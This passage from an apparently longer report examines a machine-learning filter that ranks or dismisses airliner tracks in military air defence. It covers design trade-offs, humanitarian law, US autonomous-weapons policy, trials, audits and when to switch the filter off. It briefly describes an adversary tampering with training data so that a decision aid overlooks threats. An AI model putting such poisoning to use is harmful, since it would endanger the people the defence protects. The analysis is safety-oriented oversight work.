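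The first message also has an alternative that does not use machine learning. Showing ADS-B traffic beside the radar tracks would identify most airliners on a normal day, and might have been enough for the soldiers at Borris. Lewis (2019), writing for CNA, found that in friendly-fire incidents someone in the force usually knew the target was friendly, but the information did not reach the shooter.

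#### Why the answers differ

| | Ranking filter | Dismissing filter | Firing aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of unfamiliar conditions | The order gets worse, but every track stays on the list | Many wrong dismissals may occur together | Airliners lose a warning or begin to look like targets |
| Data needed to justify it | Enough to show that other aircraft come near the top | Thousands of independent tests, with separate results for each important type | Engagements and near misses, which militaries rarely publish |
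| Who supplies the judgement | The operator, who decides when to stop checking | The commander, who sets the threshold in advance | The person authorised to fire, often within minutes |
| Non-learning alternative | Put unmatched tracks first | Dismiss matched tracks | Show civil traffic beside radar tracks |
| Best use of machine learning | Sorting tracks when broadcasts fail | Vetoing doubtful dismissals | Warning a crew to hold fire |

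The designs use the same prediction but differ in what happens after an error. If the system ranks a track wrongly, the operator can correct the error on reaching that track, provided there is time. If the system wrongly dismisses a track, the operator is no longer prompted to look at it, and no error can be corrected once a missile has hit.

The comparison therefore favours fielding a ranking filter first, because it needs the least proof, helps most where the flight-plan rule is weakest, and collects the records needed to judge a dismissing filter. A hold-fire warning is also worth developing, but as a separate product with its own tests. The numbers above do not support using a missing airliner label as evidence for an attack.

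Another advantage of the flight-plan rule is that its failures are easy to explain. An operator can see that a plan is missing or that a broadcast is four kilometres out of place. But the rule depends on current plans and working broadcasts, so it needs maintenance and monitoring, as a classifier does.

### What the law requires

States, commanders and crews have legal duties regardless of what the software shows. Under Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected.

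The Protocol's detailed rules mainly protect civilians and civilian objects on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 separately requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

The *HPCR Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009) is a non-binding restatement of existing law by a group of experts convened at Harvard. It states that a force should use the best means available in the circumstances to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective before attacking it. The relevant evidence it lists includes visual identification, radio replies, radar and infrared signatures, identification codes, speed, altitude and information from air traffic control. An airliner filter combines much of the same evidence.

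#### Doubt about civilian status

Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It also presumes that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are not in military use. The HPCR manual applies this presumption to airliners and adds that an airliner does not lose its protection merely by entering a no-fly zone.

A filter could easily reverse, by accident, the presumption that an aircraft is civilian. If crews learn to treat every track the filter doesn't dismiss as hostile, they will treat an airliner with a broken transponder as hostile until it is shown to be civilian. The filter's failure to dismiss a track should therefore never count as evidence that the aircraft is a military objective. Designers can help by labelling such tracks "not yet identified" instead of "non-airliner".

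A filter may also raise the standard that a crew has to meet. What a crew can feasibly do depends on the information and time available, and reading a warning already on the display takes a second. A commander who fired despite a warning that read "probably an airliner" would have to explain what outweighed it.

#### Protection of civil aircraft

After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, killing 269 people, the members of ICAO added Article 3 *bis* to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The article, which took effect in 1998, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and to avoid endangering the people aboard when intercepting one. It preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence, so it does not settle how much force a state may use against a hijacked airliner used as a weapon.

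A correct airliner label is highly relevant to these duties but does not settle every case. Flight FZ1073 was still a civil aircraft while, prosecutors say, its co-pilot was trying to crash it. A filter could not help decide the main legal question there, whether the threat was immediate and certain enough for the state to lawfully use force against an aircraft carrying passengers.

#### Feigning civilian status

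Article 37 of Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary's trust in a legal protection with the intention of betraying it. Its examples include feigning civilian status. A bomber that broadcast an airline's identity in order to approach and attack would be a clear case. The article's wording applies less clearly to a military aircraft that uses the same disguise only to collect intelligence or get home.

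If an adversary breaks this ban, genuine airliners keep their protection.

#### A duty to use the technology?

Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) distinguish in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* between the duty not to attack civilians and the duty to take precautions that protect them, and argue that debates about military AI have neglected the second. They suggest software that recognises a red cross or red crescent and alerts the operator. The symbol doesn't prove that a site is protected, because someone may be misusing it, but the alert catches cases a crew has missed. A hold-fire warning for airliners would work the same way.

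Lewis and Ilachinski also propose alerts for mistaken associations, where a system confuses a civilian vehicle with a threat and continues to follow it. The idea applies directly to air defence, because aircraft tracks can swap identities when they cross. Lewis and Ilachinski had analysed several thousand incidents of civilian harm, but they did not find militaries fielding equipment to prevent such harm. Militaries may therefore be reluctant to buy a hold-fire warning even if it works.

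### Whether Directive 3000.09 applies

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive to November 2012 and lists its latest update as January 2023.

The 2023 text covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a filter that ranks or dismisses tracks on a surveillance display, with no connection to a weapon, would normally fall outside it.

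Installing the same filter in a Patriot battery could change the answer. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets or bring them to an operator's attention. If the battery worked in automatic mode and engaged tracks partly because the filter had not classified them as airliners, the filter would contribute to target selection, even if its developer described it as a sorting tool.

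Weapon systems covered by the directive must be tested realistically and designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". These requirements would not apply to a filter outside the directive, even if it delayed the defence against an attack by wrongly dismissing a threat as an airliner.

The 2023 directive may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 required the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report by the think tank CSIS. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, so anyone fielding a US filter should check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

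A week after the order, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking what protections would accompany any change that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. CSIS wants a wider definition that would treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

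A filter that only ranks or dismisses tracks does not do all of those things, but it could be part of such a system. The cautious course is to apply the directive's testing standards to any filter whose output can reach a weapon, even before lawyers settle the definition.

### Conditions for use

#### A trial beside existing procedures

The filter should first run without showing operators its output. Operators identify every track as usual, while the software records which tracks it would have ranked low or dismissed. Evaluators can then test the filter against identifications it did not influence. In Project Overwatch, the F-35 pilot saw the old and new identifications together, which helps in comparing the systems but makes it harder to know what the pilot would have concluded alone.

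Developers should run the flight-plan rule on the same tracks as the learned filter. If the rule dismisses 8,500 airliners in a week and the learned filter dismisses 8,700, machine learning has saved only 200 checks. Developers can then weigh those 200 against any extra wrong dismissals by the learned filter.

In a second stage, crews should use the filter on some shifts and not on others. The most important result is how quickly they identify aircraft that are not airliners. If they are no faster with the filter, it has not achieved its purpose, however accurate it is.

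Lewis recommends detailed measurements rather than observers' general approval, and experiments in varied missions that combine live or exercise data with simulation. Exercises for a filter should include military transports on civil routes and crews trying to pass as airliners. Results should be kept separate for each place and condition, because an average score would hide differences between them. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes criteria for the maturity of military AI, treats performance that varies between operational scenarios as a problem in itself.

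The trial should also cover the training data. Lewis warns that an adversary could tamper with the data so that a decision aid overlooks threats. Public ADS-B collections accept broadcasts from anyone with a transmitter, so developers need to check the recordings against radar before training on them.

#### Random audits

Once the filter is dismissing tracks, operators should fully identify a random sample. Suppose that it dismisses 2,000 tracks a day and they audit 5 per cent, or 100. The chance of finding at least one error in a day depends heavily on the true error rate:

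| Share of dismissals that are wrong | Chance that one day's audit finds an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Audits like this quickly reveal a filter that has broken down, but they would take months to show that a good filter had become ten times worse. The auditors also need evidence the filter did not use, such as a camera image or a call to civil controllers, because rechecking the same broadcast would repeat any mistake in it.

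#### Limits by place and time

Probasco and colleagues advise commanders to specify the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system. A commander might allow a filter to dismiss tracks only on named air routes, above 6,000 metres, and more than 150 kilometres from a defended site. An aircraft flying at 230 metres per second takes almost 11 minutes to cover that distance, which leaves time to notice a change of course. Nearer the site, the filter could still rank tracks but not dismiss them.

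The distance should depend on how much time the crew needs. Lewis gives a similar example from Iraq and Afghanistan, where US forces had mistakenly fired on civilians at checkpoints. They reduced the risk partly by choosing positions that gave soldiers more time to react.

#### Certification of operators and updates

Probasco and colleagues recommend classroom and practical training, with formal examinations for people who use AI in lethal decisions. They also recommend certifying whole units repeatedly, because personnel and conditions change. An examination for a filter should test whether operators can cope when the software is wrong, so it should include a track wrongly dismissed, a jammed broadcast and a display on which every remaining track is harmless.

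Software updates complicate the decision to field a filter. Lockheed Martin's Jake Wertz, quoted in The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026), calls it essential that engineers can reprogram a model on the ground in time for the next sortie. Fast updates help against new signals, but an updated filter may make errors that its predecessor did not. A reasonable compromise is to let the new version rank tracks immediately but not dismiss any until it passes a rerun of the stored tests.

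#### Incident records

The system should store the evidence, threshold and software version behind each dismissal, and anything the operator did in response. Wrong dismissals that caused no harm should be recorded too, because they are far more common than disasters. Probasco and colleagues propose a central collection of incident reports and a responsible AI officer in each unit, similar to the safety officers that units already have. They also want the military to publish some reports, which could help other forces and make an accident less likely to look like aggression.

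### When to switch the filter off

Probasco and colleagues argue that a commander should be able to reverse a deployment and should end it when conditions change in ways that affect performance. Distribution shift is therefore enough reason to withdraw a filter, even if nobody has yet found a track it wrongly dismissed as an airliner, because the tests that justified using it covered conditions that no longer exist.

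Audits would take too long to prove harm, but changes in the filter's inputs are often visible immediately. In the invented picture, about 86 of 100 tracks normally match both a broadcast and a flight plan. If tracks vary independently, that number would rarely fall below 75 by chance. Jamming half the broadcasts would reduce it to about 43, and the system could raise an alarm within seconds. Real traffic varies by hour and season, so a unit would have to set the alarm threshold from its own recordings.

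| Sign | What has probably changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer tracks match a broadcast | Jamming or a failed receiver | Stop dismissing, continue ranking by radar evidence |
| Airspace closes or airlines cancel many flights | Routes and base rates | Stop dismissing until planners have updated both |
| Technicians replace or realign the radar | Track errors and positions | Repeat the tests on the new tracks |
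| An audit finds a wrong dismissal | Possibly only one case, possibly a whole group | Stop dismissing similar tracks while someone investigates |
| Intelligence reports imitation of airliners | The adversary's behaviour | Require physical evidence or stop dismissing |

Stopping the filter can overload the operator. If it returned 84 dismissed tracks to the list at once, and each took 30 seconds to identify, the operator would have 42 minutes of extra work while dealing with whatever caused the alarm. The system should stop dismissing new tracks immediately and return those already dismissed in order of risk, starting with tracks that are close to defended sites or not broadcasting.

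Any operator should be able to stop the filter's dismissals without asking permission. Restarting them should need a commander's approval and a recorded reason. This makes unnecessary stops more likely, but they will usually lead only to some extra checks.

A mass attack makes the decision much harder, because the crew has the least time to check airliners when the filter's evidence is weakest. Probasco and colleagues observe that some decision aids may suit only extreme situations in which commanders accept high risks. They cite the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that crews allow to fire by itself only under strict conditions. A commander might likewise accept more wrong dismissals from the filter for an hour to concentrate on approaching missiles. That decision needs limits written beforehand, including an expiry time, and the crew should have a ranked list available as an alternative.

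Before the filter is first used in operations, the unit should rehearse a full shift with the filter off and heavy traffic. If the crew can't keep up, the unit needs more trained operators or help from a neighbouring centre. Otherwise, the commander will hesitate to switch the filter off when there are signs that it should be off.
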